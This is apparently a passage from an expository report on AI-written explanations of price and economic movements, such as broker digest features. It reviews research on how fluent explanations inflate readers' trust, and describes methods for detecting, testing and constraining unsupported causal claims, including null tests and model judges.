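Brokers and finance websites now offer the public explanations of price moves. The US trading app Robinhood has Cortex Digests, short AI-written summaries for popular shares and all the cryptocurrencies it trades. At their British launch, Robinhood (2025) advertised them as decoding "what's driving stock price movements". The legal notice, Robinhood's *Cortex Digests Disclosure* (2025), describes them more cautiously as giving context for why a price "may be moving". In the US, the digests come with a $5 monthly subscription, according to Robinhood's *Cortex Digests*.

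Robinhood's *Cortex Digests methodology* lists the digests' sources as news services (such as Benzinga and MT Newswires), research reports, analyst ratings, market data, customers' combined trading activity and technical indicators. A related product that covers a customer's whole portfolio also uses reports on unemployment, inflation and GDP growth.

These sources differ in how well they support a causal claim. A report of a failed drug trial, published minutes before a company's shares fall, is good evidence of a cause. Technical indicators, such as the average price over the past 200 days, are calculated from the price. "The share fell below its 200-day average" therefore only describes the price move, although traders who follow this signal may then sell. Customers' trading is open to reverse causation, because people may buy a share after it has gone up.

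Robinhood says it uses guardrails to check the digests for factual consistency, style and compliance. Such a check could catch a wrong price or an invented analyst rating, but could easily miss a sentence that links a correct price to a correct headline without evidence that one affected the other. The methodology page gives no error rate, mentions no outside audit, and doesn't explain what the software writes when nothing in the news explains a move.

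Journalists often give no reason for an ordinary day's move, as the sample from Baker and colleagues showed. A digest that always gives a reason will explain many moves that a journalist would leave unexplained.

In its legal notice, Robinhood doesn't guarantee the accuracy of information from third parties, says it hasn't verified their statements, and disclaims any duty to update a digest that becomes inaccurate. Robinhood reports that hundreds of thousands of customers had used the digests by August 2025 and that 95% of those it surveyed in the US loved them. Customers praised the digests as relevant and up to date but had no practical way to judge whether the stated causes were correct.

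Other companies make similar offers, in wording that ranges from cautious to certain. Charles Schwab (2026), a large US broker, describes its AI summaries as context on factors that "may potentially be impacting" a client's portfolio. Google promotes AI-powered "key moments" on its finance app's charts that "explain why a stock moved". Delta, a portfolio-tracking app, promises to explain "exactly why your portfolio is moving". Delta uses much the same kind of material as Robinhood, including market data, earnings, news and events, so its stronger promise doesn't reflect stronger evidence.

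Some of the explanations these products give are simple arithmetic. If half of a portfolio is in one share that falls by 4% and the rest doesn't change, the portfolio falls by 2%, and it is correct to write that the share caused the fall. Charles Schwab summarises up to five of the holdings that have moved most since the previous day, which helps a client find such contributions. Why the share itself fell is a separate question, and a summary that covers both in one paragraph can make its explanation of the share's fall seem as certain as the arithmetic.

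Even the arithmetic depends on current prices. Charles Schwab's *Portfolio Insights Disclosure* warns that some rarely traded securities may have stale prices. If the software updates a price that is two days old, it may look for a cause in the wrong day's news.

The broker eToro has a feature called "Why is it Moving?", which usually appears only when a share moves significantly, according to FX News Group's *eToro introduces "Why is it Moving?" feature*. This restriction is sensible because large moves are more likely to have an identifiable cause, and the software doesn't have to produce a reason for every small change.

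### Effects on readers

An unsupported explanation does less harm if readers can recognise it. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether well-written explanations help someone judge a forecast. Models explained forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use from SHAP values, which measure how much each input contributed to a forecast. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, stood in for human readers and made 2,730 judgments.

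In one experiment, the models had to estimate how large the forecast's error was, choosing from four size ranges. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5:

| Text supplied with the data | Correct judgments | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Explanation of this forecast | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Explanation of a different forecast | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The researchers conclude that text raises confidence and that its content hardly matters. The evidence for this is weak. The irrelevant explanation raised confidence by a small amount, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The task may also have been too hard for any explanation to help. A reader who always chose the second-smallest range would have been right 48.3% of the time, slightly more often than the models were in any of the three conditions.

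The clearest result comes from an experiment in which the researchers corrupted the input data, for example by making past consumption unusually low in winter. This made the forecasts unreliable, but the explanations described them as if nothing were wrong. The models identified 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without an explanation, but only 15% with one. For normal data, explanations increased the share of forecasts correctly judged reliable from 95.0% to 98.3%. Explanations therefore made the models more likely to judge any forecast reliable, which reduced accuracy on bad forecasts far more than it increased accuracy on good ones.

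The same could happen with false breaks. If an algorithm reports a break that isn't there, a paragraph about a plausible event on that date could convince a reader that the break is real. But the experiment didn't involve people, and the researchers acknowledge that human readers might respond differently.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, did test people. They recruited high-school graduates and showed each of them eight hard science and mathematics problems with an AI answer, half of which were wrong. There were 25 participants in each of five groups, and they earned a bonus for judging the answers correctly. The table gives the results for three of the groups, with the last column calculated from the published accuracy figures:

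| Text shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9% | 53% |
| Argument that the answer is correct | 75.0% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 47% |

One-sided arguments made people more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. Seeing arguments both for and against an answer helped them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so Palod and colleagues recommend two-sided explanations. Each percentage comes from only about 100 judgments, so a difference of six points could easily be due to chance. The increase from 60.9% to 75.0% is less likely to be.

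Most market commentary resembles the one-sided version, because it gives a cause and the reasons for it. A two-sided commentary on the invented unemployment table would present the case that the tax reform was the cause, then the case that the export slump was. Palod and colleagues also cite a study by Kim and co-authors, in which explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced their reliance on wrong ones.

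Explanations can also improve people's judgment. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how far one party should trust another. With model-written explanations, their accuracy rose by about 29% and their confidence by about 25%. Readers who follow a model's reasoning will usually be right if that reasoning is usually sound, but Palod and colleagues deliberately made half of the answers wrong. An investor reading a digest doesn't know how often its explanations are right, and can't tell from the next day's share price whether the stated cause was correct.

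## Detecting causal claims that the data do not support

An editor can check in five steps whether a commentary has evidence for the causes it states:

1. Split the text into single claims.
2. Classify each claim by how strongly it asserts a cause.
3. Compare the claim with the summary table.
4. Check any outside source the writer gives.
5. Flag every claim that still lacks support.

### Splitting the text

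The invented commentary reads, "Unemployment jumped because of the recession, then fell thanks to government stimulus." This sentence contains six claims: unemployment jumped, there was a recession, the recession caused the jump, unemployment then fell, there was a stimulus, and the stimulus caused the fall. An editor who judged the sentence as a whole might approve it because the figures are right.

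Splitting commentary into separate claims can also lose a claim. A program would probably split "Unemployment fell after the government announced its stimulus" into the fall, the announcement and their order. All three may be true, but they leave out the suggestion that the stimulus lowered unemployment. A program that splits commentary should therefore list an implied cause as a separate claim.

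### Classifying causal language

Wang and Yu (2025), in *Causal Interpretations in Observational Studies*, worked with medical studies in which researchers observe patients without assigning their treatment. They used 3,061 example sentences to train BioBERT, a language model for biomedical text, to recognise four levels of claim:

| Class | Typical words | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | "lead to", "increase", "contribute to" | The stimulus led to lower unemployment |
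| Conditional causal | "may", "might", "appear to", "probably" | The stimulus may have lowered unemployment |
| Correlational | "associated with", "linked with" | The stimulus was associated with lower unemployment |
| None | No causal or correlational wording | Unemployment averaged 5.8% |

In the invented commentary, "because of" and "thanks to" introduce two causal claims, and the other four claims belong to the class "none".

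Wang and Yu then applied a simpler version to the conclusions of 81,132 abstracts and found that 31.0% contained at least one causal sentence. This version scored 0.89 on macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with missed or false detections and weights each class equally.

The 31.0% does not measure the rate of causal overreach, because Wang and Yu did not assess how strong the evidence in each study was, and some observational methods can justify a causal conclusion. They also calculated the percentage after removing conclusions that made neither a causal nor a correlational claim. Before that step, about 24% of the 104,508 conclusions contained a causal sentence.

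This count merged the conditional class with the correlational one because earlier research had found that general readers struggle to tell the two apart. "The stimulus may have lowered unemployment" would therefore count as a correlation. Carro and colleagues instead counted a headline with the word "might" as causal. The same commentary tool could appear to make few unsupported causal claims under the first rule and many under the second, so a developer who audits economic commentary should report conditional claims separately.

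Economic prose uses causal verbs that a list based on medical abstracts is likely to miss. "High interest rates weighed on hiring" and "cheap credit fuelled the recovery" both state a cause without using any of the words in the table. Adding more verbs to the list produces false alarms, because some verbs also appear in sentences that make no causal claim. "Increased" is causal in "the reform increased unemployment" but descriptive in "unemployment increased". Similarly, "energy drove inflation in May" may only mean that energy prices made the largest arithmetical contribution to the index.

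Hedges also cause detection errors. In "The stimulus, which may end next year, lowered unemployment", the word "may" qualifies the end date, not the causal claim, so a program that searches for single words would wrongly class the sentence as conditional. "No evidence shows that the stimulus lowered unemployment" contains a causal verb but expresses causal caution. Empty hedges such as "please consider carefully" earn no credit for caution on Okumura's scale.

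A language model can resolve many of these cases from context. In *All That Glisters Is Not Gold*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used keyword patterns to sort financial news where the wording was explicit and GPT-4.1 to sort the rest.

### Checking the figures

A program can use a summary table to check most descriptions, including "jumped" and "fell", by arithmetic. The developer has to define a jump, for example as a change of more than twice the spread of the previous segment, which here would be 0.4 points.

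Checking a claim is harder when the model must first find the right data. *TSVer* (Strong and Vlachos, 2025) contains 304 real claims from 41 fact-checking organisations and 400 yearly data series on subjects such as emissions and population. A model had to select the relevant series, countries and years, then choose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough information, or conflicting evidence, which includes cherry-picked dates.

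Strong and Vlachos set aside 24 claims as examples and tested the models on the remaining 280. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of mid-2025, gave the right verdict for 178 of them (63.57%), GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, for 176 (62.86%), and Mistral Large for 174 (62.14%). These differences are too small to rank the models. Journalists mostly check claims they suspect are false, and 53.95% of the claims in the full collection are refuted, so a program that always answered "refuted" would score about 54%. The three models scored only 8 to 10 points higher. Models released since then may do better.

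Some of the errors came from choosing the wrong dates. Gemini checked a claim Boris Johnson made in 2021 about British emissions and economic growth. It correctly started the period in 1990 but ended it in 2019, which left out the first year of the pandemic, and found support for a claim that the human fact-checkers had disputed. A program that checks a commentary against a fixed summary table doesn't have to choose dates, so it should make fewer errors of this kind.

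When Strong and Vlachos weighted all four verdicts equally, Gemini scored only 54.10 out of 100 on a combined measure of missed and false verdicts. This suggests that it did worse on the less common verdicts, and most causal claims about a summary table should be labelled "not enough information".

### Three labels for support

To audit written explanations, Chen and colleagues used a model to label each claim about a time series as supported, unsupported or not verifiable. A claim counts as "unsupported" only if the data clearly contradict it, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. If the data can't settle the claim, the label is "not verifiable."

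Most causal claims cannot be verified in this sense. A table of unemployment rates cannot contradict "thanks to government stimulus". A checker that looks only for contradictions would therefore pass all six claims in the invented commentary, while one that requires support would reject four. If a developer reports that 0% of claims were unsupported, readers need to know which check produced the figure.

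Dates can contradict a causal claim. If parliament first proposed the stimulus in quarter 24, the stimulus can't have started a fall that began in quarter 21. But in most commentary the supposed cause does come first, so the dates don't show whether the claim is true.

The judge's instructions can also make it leave out causal claims before it labels anything. Chen and colleagues told their judge not to extract external claims that the series couldn't verify, which was reasonable because they were testing how well systems read the data. Applied to the invented commentary, the same instruction would leave only "unemployment jumped" and "unemployment then fell". The table supports both claims, so the audit would give the commentary a perfect score even though it gives no evidence for either of the causes it names.

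Having only two labels creates the opposite problem. Strong and Vlachos also tested PASTA, a model that checks statements against tables and can label them only true or false. To score it, they had to count every verdict other than "supported" as "refuted". An editor who used such a program might conclude that the stimulus did not lower unemployment, which the table doesn't show either.

### Checking outside sources

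Suppose the statistician reveals the country and the dates, and the writer cites official GDP figures for the recession and a budget law for the stimulus. The editor has to check whether both events happened and, separately, whether the sources support the causal link.

*Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) describes a way of checking events in which a language model must find a working web address for each claim, record the date of access and copy a short supporting quotation. The model also records when the event was announced and when it occurred, which matters when a government announces a stimulus months before spending the money. The procedure discards an event if sources contradict each other and the conflict can't be resolved.

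The same procedure excludes evidence first published after the period under study, so that a forecast can't use knowledge of the outcome. This rule would be a mistake for most commentary on past data because it would exclude revised GDP figures and nearly every careful study of what the stimulus achieved. An editor needs the rule only if the commentary describes what people knew at the time.

To check the causal link, an editor could use a criterion from *EconCausal* (2025), which tests models on causal findings from economics papers. Its scoring guide covers whether an identification strategy supports the claimed effect, and excludes correlations, descriptive statistics and theoretical conjectures. The budget law would fail this test, as would a newspaper article that only states that the stimulus worked. A study comparing regions that received different amounts of money for unrelated reasons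 could pass.

The checker also needs the source for comparison, as an experiment by Jiang and colleagues shows. They had GPT-4.1 alter 1,826 paragraphs of real financial news in one of four ways. In 338 of them, it changed the explanation, for example by attributing a company's lower profits to expensive raw materials instead of new tariffs. The researchers then showed 14 models one paragraph at a time and asked whether it was genuine. The best model was right 53.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. When shown the original and altered paragraphs side by side, models identified the type of alteration with 85% to 97% accuracy.

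The low score is unsurprising, because a fluent paragraph that attributes a fall in profits to raw materials often contains no sign that the original attributed it to tariffs. A human editor would have to look it up as well. The high score shows that models are good at comparing two texts, but not that they can identify why profits fell, since the original article could also have been wrong about the cause.

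### Flagging what remains

Suppose the official figures show that GDP fell in quarters 13 and 14, and the budget law confirms that stimulus spending began in quarter 20. The invented commentary then comes through the five steps as follows:

| Claim | Strength | Summary table | Outside source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment jumped | None | Supported | Not needed | Pass |
| There was a recession | None | Not verifiable | Two falls in GDP | Pass under the two-quarter rule |
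| The recession caused the jump | Causal | Not verifiable | Nothing on the cause | Flag |
| Unemployment then fell | None | Supported | Not needed | Pass |
| There was a stimulus | None | Not verifiable | Budget law | Pass |
| The stimulus caused the fall | Causal | Not verifiable | Nothing on the cause | Flag |

Small errors at each step add up. If splitting preserves 95% of the causal claims, the classifier recognises 90% of those, and the later checks flag 90% of the unsupported ones that reach them, the procedure catches about 77% of the unsupported causal claims (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9) and leaves the rest unmarked.

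### Null tests as an audit

Checking claims one by one doesn't show how readily a commentary tool invents causes in general. A developer can measure this with null tests, using data for which the right answer is known in advance:

| Test | What the developer changes | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random series | Replaces the real series with a random walk | Describe the movement and report that the data show no cause |
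| False break | Starts a new segment at an arbitrary date in a stable series | Report no real change |
| Shuffled dates | Moves the dates of the listed events at random | Don't explain a break by an event that happens to fall near it |
| Reversed signs | Turns every rise into a fall and every fall into a rise | Describe the new direction and drop explanations that no longer fit |

The test data have to be realistic. Independent random numbers jump from quarter to quarter in a way that no unemployment rate does, and a model may detect this. A random walk with realistic step sizes is a harder test because it contains convincing slumps and recoveries. For the tests with shuffled dates and reversed signs, the developer should use an unnamed country and invented events. Otherwise a model trained on the real history could reasonably reject the data because they contradict it.

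Reversing the signs exposes explanations that would fit any data. If a tool attributes a rise in unemployment to a tax reform, then attributes the fall in the reversed series to the same reform, the figures can't have been its evidence in both cases.

Financial researchers use a similar comparison, called a placebo after the dummy pill in drug trials. *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues, 2026) covers 4.57 million news articles about US companies and compares each company's shares with a benchmark based on how those shares usually move with the market. From the sixth to the twentieth trading day after the news, shares did worse than the benchmark by an average of 0.62% when the news was good and 0.63% when it was bad.

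Shares did worse than the benchmark after both good and bad news, but they also did worse after the 364,405 cases of neutral news. When the researchers subtracted the average for neutral news about companies of similar size, the effects of good and bad news were both within 0.02 percentage points of zero. The data therefore don't support the explanation a commentator might easily give, that investors overreacted to good news and were slow to absorb bad news.

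Shares also lagged on days without any news, so publicity wasn't the reason. Kargarzadeh and colleagues conclude that the benchmark didn't fit this period well. The mistake could have looked like a profitable discovery, because betting against the direction of news about product launches and partnerships at small companies would have earned 15.8% a year before costs. But betting against every small company in the news would have earned 15.9%.

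The placebo didn't remove every pattern. After earnings reports, shares still moved a further 0.22% in the direction of the news. The researchers present even this as a description, not proof that news moves prices, partly because journalists often write about price moves that have already happened.

### Calculating a false-explanation rate

The equivalent of neutral news for a commentary tool is a table with nothing to explain. Suppose a developer makes 200 tables from random walks, and the tool names a cause for 50 of them. Its false-explanation rate is 50/200, or 25%. The standard error is

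√(0.25 × 0.75 / 200) ≈ 0.031

and 1.96 standard errors on either side give a 95% interval of about 19% to 31%. If the tool had named no cause for any of the 200 tables, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

This calculation assumes 200 independent results. If the developer made only 20 tables and ran the tool ten times on each, answers about the same table would tend to agree. When n answers have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth about

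n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent answers. With ten runs and a correlation of 0.5, each table provides the equivalent of 1.8 independent answers, so the 200 commentaries are worth about 36. The interval widens to between 11% and 39%.

The developer can compare how often the tool names a cause for random tables with how often it does so for tables that come with good evidence, such as data from a comparison country. If it names a cause for 25% of the random tables and 90% of the others, it is 3.6 times as likely to name one when there is good evidence. If the two rates were equal, readers could infer nothing from the tool naming a cause.

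### How far to trust a model judge

Reading hundreds of commentaries takes time, so developers often use a model judge to count the causes or assess the evidence. Judges can agree closely with people. Chen and colleagues found that a judge agreed with a human annotator, who hadn't seen its labels, on 95.8% of 240 claims. On the harder question of whether an explanation's reasoning was valid, agreement was 89% across 100 explanations. But the 240 claims were about the data series, so the 95.8% figure doesn't show how well the judge would assess a cause from outside the data.

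A test in *TSQueryBench* (Sivalingam, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation, because none of its planted errors was a false cause. The test used 500 artificial series, each paired with three explanations: one correct, one with figures off by up to 15%, and one wrong about something basic, such as the date of a spike or whether there was a break at all. Six models, several of them small, labelled each explanation separately. Their accuracy ranged from 29% to 72%, compared with 33% for guessing. On explanations of structural breaks, the best model reached 95%.

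Sivalingam and colleagues conclude that models are much better at judging explanations than at writing them. For the weaker models, guessing accounts for much of the gap, because random guessing gets a third of the labels right but almost never produces a correct explanation. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, labelled 35% of explanations correctly and wrote correct ones 31% of the time.

Judges may be least reliable when an error comes with a plausible explanation. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models that assess answers to questions about images. When a plausible explanation was added, the judges accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had previously called "definitely incorrect". The questions were not about economics, but commentary that blames a recession for unemployment also offers a convincing explanation, and a judge may already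 favour it. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) reviews evidence that models' causal judgments depend heavily on associations from their training, even when the data they are given support a different conclusion.

Adding judges helps less than it seems, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked ten judges which of two answers was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21. By the formula above, ten such judges provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agree.

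Better models still tended to make the same errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. At that correlation, two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time will both be wrong on nearly 5% of the questions, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent.

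Choosing judges from different companies may not help either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between leading judges from the same company and those from different ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialised decision models, a cheaper kind of automatic judge, agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The study couldn't determine whether the cause was shared training, overly literal reading, unclear rules or disagreement among the human raters.

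Combining strong and weak judges gives more independent votes but not necessarily better decisions. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the group became equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. The mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly below the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

Null tests make the judge's work easier. Any cause that a commentary names for a random series is unsupported, so the judge only has to recognise that the text names one and can ignore whether it sounds plausible. The developer can measure the remaining errors by labelling a sample by hand, including sentences with "weighed on", "fuelled" and misplaced hedges. Suppose the sample shows that the judge detects 80% of the commentaries that name a cause and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't. If the judge reports a false-explanation rate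 of 25%, the corrected rate is

(0.25 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) ≈ 0.27

or about 27%. The correction is small here because the judge's missed causes and false alarms partly cancel out. If it detected only half of the commentaries that name a cause, the same reported rate of 25% would mean a true rate of about 44%.

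## Constraining what a model may say about causes

If a tool names causes for 27% of random tables, its developer can change the prompt, the form of the output, the evidence supplied to the model or the later checks on the output. The methods in this section run roughly from weakest to strongest, and developers can combine them.

### Instructions in the prompt

The easiest method is to add a sentence to the prompt. A strict instruction requires the model to describe the figures without giving causes. A looser one allows causes if the model marks them as speculation.

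Instructions change what models write. In Okumura's experiment, about 90% of incautious answers became cautious after a request to reconsider them causally. But models don't follow instructions reliably, as shown by the failed attempts to make them ignore recalled history, and a badly chosen instruction can backfire. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 model-written summaries with the original texts. It counted a conclusion as broad if it covered a whole group instead of the people studied, turned a past result into a present-tense one, or recommended an action. When the prompt asked the model to avoid inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion were about 1.9 times as high as with a plain request for a summary. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. ChatGPT-4o's summaries of those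 abstracts contained 65 broad conclusions with the plain request and 80 with the request for accuracy.

The study covers models available up to March 2025 and examines the breadth of their claims, not claims about causes. Some broad conclusions are also justified. Still, a developer can't assume that telling a model to "be accurate" will make its commentary more careful, and should try any such wording on null tests first.

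A ban on specific words is more precise, but a model can avoid those words and still imply a cause through the order in which it presents events. If the model must instead mark speculation, it can write "The stimulus may have lowered unemployment," which still offers the reader one cause and no reason to prefer it to another, such as a recovery in exports. A better instruction is to state which evidence is missing.

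Developers can also lower the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choice is. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. A lower temperature also makes answers more repeatable, so any remaining mistakes will recur.

### Separate fields for descriptions and causes

A developer can replace free prose with a form that has a field for each kind of statement. A program then checks the fields and assembles the text. For the second half of the invented commentary, the form might look like this:

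| Field | Entry | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Average unemployment fell by 1.3 points | Recalculate from the table |
| Label | None | Require a rule for any label |
| Event | Stimulus spending began in quarter 20 | Look up the budget law |
| Possible cause of the fall | The stimulus | Require a source for the effect |
| Source for the effect | None | Delete the cause if this is empty |
| Rival explanation | A recovery in exports | Require an entry if a cause remains |

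The program would print the description and delete the cause. It should also keep the event out of the sentence about unemployment, because the order of events will otherwise suggest the deleted cause. The form must accept "none" as a cause, because requiring one would lead the model to invent it.

*Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a form of this kind. A forecasting program predicted next month's share returns from 30 characteristics, such as past returns and trading volume. Language models then wrote about which characteristics the program relied on and how this had changed over six months. They had to cite a stored piece of evidence by its identifier for every factual claim, and they could abstain. When the data on earlier months was withheld, Qwen3-32B correctly refrained from making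 claims about trends roughly 84% of the time. The option to abstain therefore helped, but it did not prevent every unsupported claim.

Some models also had trouble with the format. Llama 3.1 8B produced usable output only 45% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for Qwen3-32B. A rigid check can reject good text, too. The program marked 158 of 800 narratives as failures because it found no claim of the type "trend", but all 158 had reported the change under another type. A model judge that read only the prose identified the right direction in 798 of the 800.

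A cause can be unsupported even when its source field is filled in. Mundhra and colleagues used a language model to extract causes from analysts' reports on the NASDAQ-100, an index of large companies, and discarded any cause without a supporting passage. In their example, the model recorded an increase in job hunting as bad for the index. The passage reports that 28.4% of people had looked for work in the past four weeks, up from 19.4% a year earlier. This supports the increase, but the passage doesn't mention share prices. The field should therefore require evidence of the effect, which a budget law would not provide, and a reviewer has to check that the source contains that evidence.

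### Retrieval and a duty to decline

A system can search for documents before the model writes, then instruct the model to name a cause only if a document supports it and otherwise to reply that it found no explanation. The system of Lukassen and colleagues gave that reply in its one test with irrelevant documents.

Mundhra and colleagues built a more elaborate system in 2026 to explain forecasts of the NASDAQ-100. It groups the causes extracted from analysts' past reports into themes, such as unemployment or tensions in the Middle East. For each theme, it retrieves related figures or news articles and adds short summaries of them to the prompt. The researchers generated 100 explanations with GPT-4o mini and used a model to judge whether these or the analysts' own were more persuasive. The analysts' explanations won 70% of comparisons, GPT-4o mini's won 15%, and the rest were ties. The researchers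 tested only five explanations by o3, a stronger model, which won half of their comparisons with the analysts' and tied the other half.

The researchers also checked whether claims contradicted a list of economic rules, such as the rule that a sustained rise in interest rates cannot cause share prices to rise. The rate of contradictions was 0.087 when the model had no summaries or examples, 0.086 with news summaries alone and 0.065 with summaries of the time series alone. Although news summaries hardly reduced contradictions, they made the explanations more persuasive, raising their persuasiveness score from −0.72 to −0.60.

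Neither measure shows whether the stated causes were right. Share prices could rise after interest rate increases if investors had feared larger ones, but the rule would reject that explanation. The rule would also accept a false explanation if it was conventional. The search starts from causes that analysts often name, and a search for news about the Middle East will usually return articles whether or not events there moved the index.

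An article can match a break in both date and topic and still provide no evidence of a cause. Lukassen and colleagues, in their system for explaining breaks, rank each document within 30 days of the break by

score = 0.7 × similarity + 0.3 × (1 − days from the break / 30)

Suppose an article about the tax reform has a similarity of 0.8 to the search text and appeared three days from the break. Its score is 0.56 + 0.27 = 0.83. A report on falling export orders, with a similarity of 0.6 and a gap of 24 days, scores 0.42 + 0.06 = 0.48. The tax article would have the same words and date even if the reform had no effect on unemployment, so its score would still be 0.83. The score therefore can't help a reader decide whether the reform raised unemployment. Only the content of an article can do that, for example a comparison between firms that paid the new tax and firms that were exempt.

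A test of share price forecasts also suggests that relevance and timing are weak guides to what moved a price. *Can News Predict the Market?* describes a system that selects articles about a company and weights them by date and by how quickly each type of event usually affects prices. In 480 test cases from 20 US companies, its forecasts did not beat simple baselines. Some of the articles may still explain earlier price moves, since prices may react before a forecaster can use the news.

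Even when a search confirms an event, if the documents contain no evidence of its effect, the model should report the event and decline to call it a cause.

### Narratives tied to a calculation

In this method, a program does the analysis and the language model only puts the result into words. Kim and colleagues gave their models progressively more of the finished calculation. The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B, where a "faithful" claim is one that cites permitted evidence and matches the stored value:

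| Evidence supplied | Faithful claims | Correct trends | Correct comparisons between characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw monthly figures | 69.6% | 34.0% | 52.5% |
| Calculated changes and trends added | 90.3% | 99.0% | 57.3% |
| Calculated comparisons added | 99.6% | 93.1% | 100% |

The model made far fewer errors once it no longer had to work out trends and comparisons. But the prose got worse. A model judge gave the narratives 4.9 out of 5 for staying within the evidence but only 2.0 for combining it into a coherent interpretation.

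Supplying the result doesn't guarantee that the model will report it correctly. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a program that predicts whether borrowers will default and calculates how much each factor adds to the risk or takes away from it. A small language model then explains the prediction. In one case, an applicant with an income of $92,000 asked to borrow $92,000, and the program put the probability of default at 94%:

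| Factor | Calculated contribution to risk | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the loan | +0.330 | Not mentioned |
| Renting a home | +0.118 | Raises risk |
| Business venture as the purpose | −0.072 | Raises risk |
| Income | −0.057 | Raises risk |
| Age | −0.009 | Raises risk |

The explanation reversed the direction of three factors and omitted the most important one, even though the prompt had listed the main factors with their directions. The researchers had removed randomness from the model's choice of words, so it would make the same mistake every time. Pratama and Tseng suggest that the model relied on its general expectations about credit instead of the evidence. Their prompt may have encouraged this, because it also asked how the case compared with "typical patterns" but gave little information about other cases.

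This one audited case, involving a 2023 model with 2.7 billion parameters, shows that a constrained prompt is not enough, but not how often such failures occur. Pratama and Tseng recommend checking automatically that the finished text names only the factors supplied, gives each one the right direction and includes the largest. If the text fails, the system prints a standard template instead. These checks need no second model and would have blocked this explanation.

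Text that passes every check is faithful to the forecasting program but may still be wrong about the economy. The program that Kim and colleagues used predicted the stock market poorly. The average correlation between its monthly ranking of shares and their actual ranking was 0.036, where 1 would be perfect. Even a small advantage can be useful to an investor who trades thousands of shares, but a narrative that is 99.6% faithful to such a program explains very little about why shares rise.

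In the credit program, a previous default ranked 16th of 17 inputs because the lender's internal grade already reflects past defaults. A faithful explanation would therefore leave out previous defaults, although they influence the decision through the grade. The ranking also depends on the method used to calculate it. The factor ranked first under one common method was eleventh under another, so "the main reason" can change even when the applicant and the prediction stay the same.

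New claims for unemployment benefits help predict unemployment but don't cause it. A higher number of claims can explain why the unemployment forecast rose, but not why unemployment did. A developer can reduce confusion between the two by requiring every sentence that gives benefit claims as a cause to be about the forecast.

Readers who already have the figures may not need a written explanation. In another experiment from the electricity study by Lukassen and colleagues, models standing in for readers judged the size of the forecast error correctly 41.7% of the time when given the calculated contributions and accuracy figures, and 39.2% of the time when also given a written explanation. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

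### A separate reviewer

A person or a second model can check every causal claim before publication. The reviewer doesn't have to produce a satisfying story, and can delete a claim, weaken it or ask for evidence.

The reviewer needs the evidence as well as the text. Pratama and Tseng note that their faulty credit explanation would pass a casual review because it was fluent and gave the right level of risk. An editor could discover the reversed factors only by comparing the explanation with the calculated contributions. Models often share errors, so a reviewer based on the same model as the writer is a weak safeguard.

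There is less evidence on how well review works. Mundhra and colleagues send contradictions back to the writing model to correct, but their comparison of the system's components doesn't isolate the effect of this step.

A developer should measure how many supported claims a reviewer rejects as well as how many unsupported ones, because a reviewer who rejected everything would let no unsupported claims through but would also remove every useful explanation. Suppose the drafts contain 100 causal claims, of which 20 have good support. If the reviewer rejects 90% of the unsupported claims and 30% of the supported ones, the published text contains 8 unsupported and 14 supported claims. The supported share rises from 20% to 64%, but readers lose six well-supported explanations.

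### A causal analysis as input

The strongest method is to supply evidence that can support a causal claim. An economist first carries out a suitable comparison, and the model reports the result. For the tax reform, the input might be:

- Estimate: the reform added 0.5 points to average unemployment in quarters 13–20.
- Uncertainty: the 95% interval runs from −0.1 to 1.1 points.
- Comparison: a neighbouring country had the same export slump and no reform.
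- Assumption: the slump alone would have had the same effect in both countries.
- Sensitivity: if the slump's effect was 31% larger in the first country, the estimate for the reform falls to zero.

The last figure follows from the earlier example. Unemployment rose by 1.6 points in the neighbouring country, and 1.6 × 1.31 is about 2.1 points, which is the whole rise in the first country.

The model may now write that the reform probably made a modest contribution, but not, without qualification, that it "raised unemployment by 0.5 points", because the interval includes zero and the estimate depends on the assumption.

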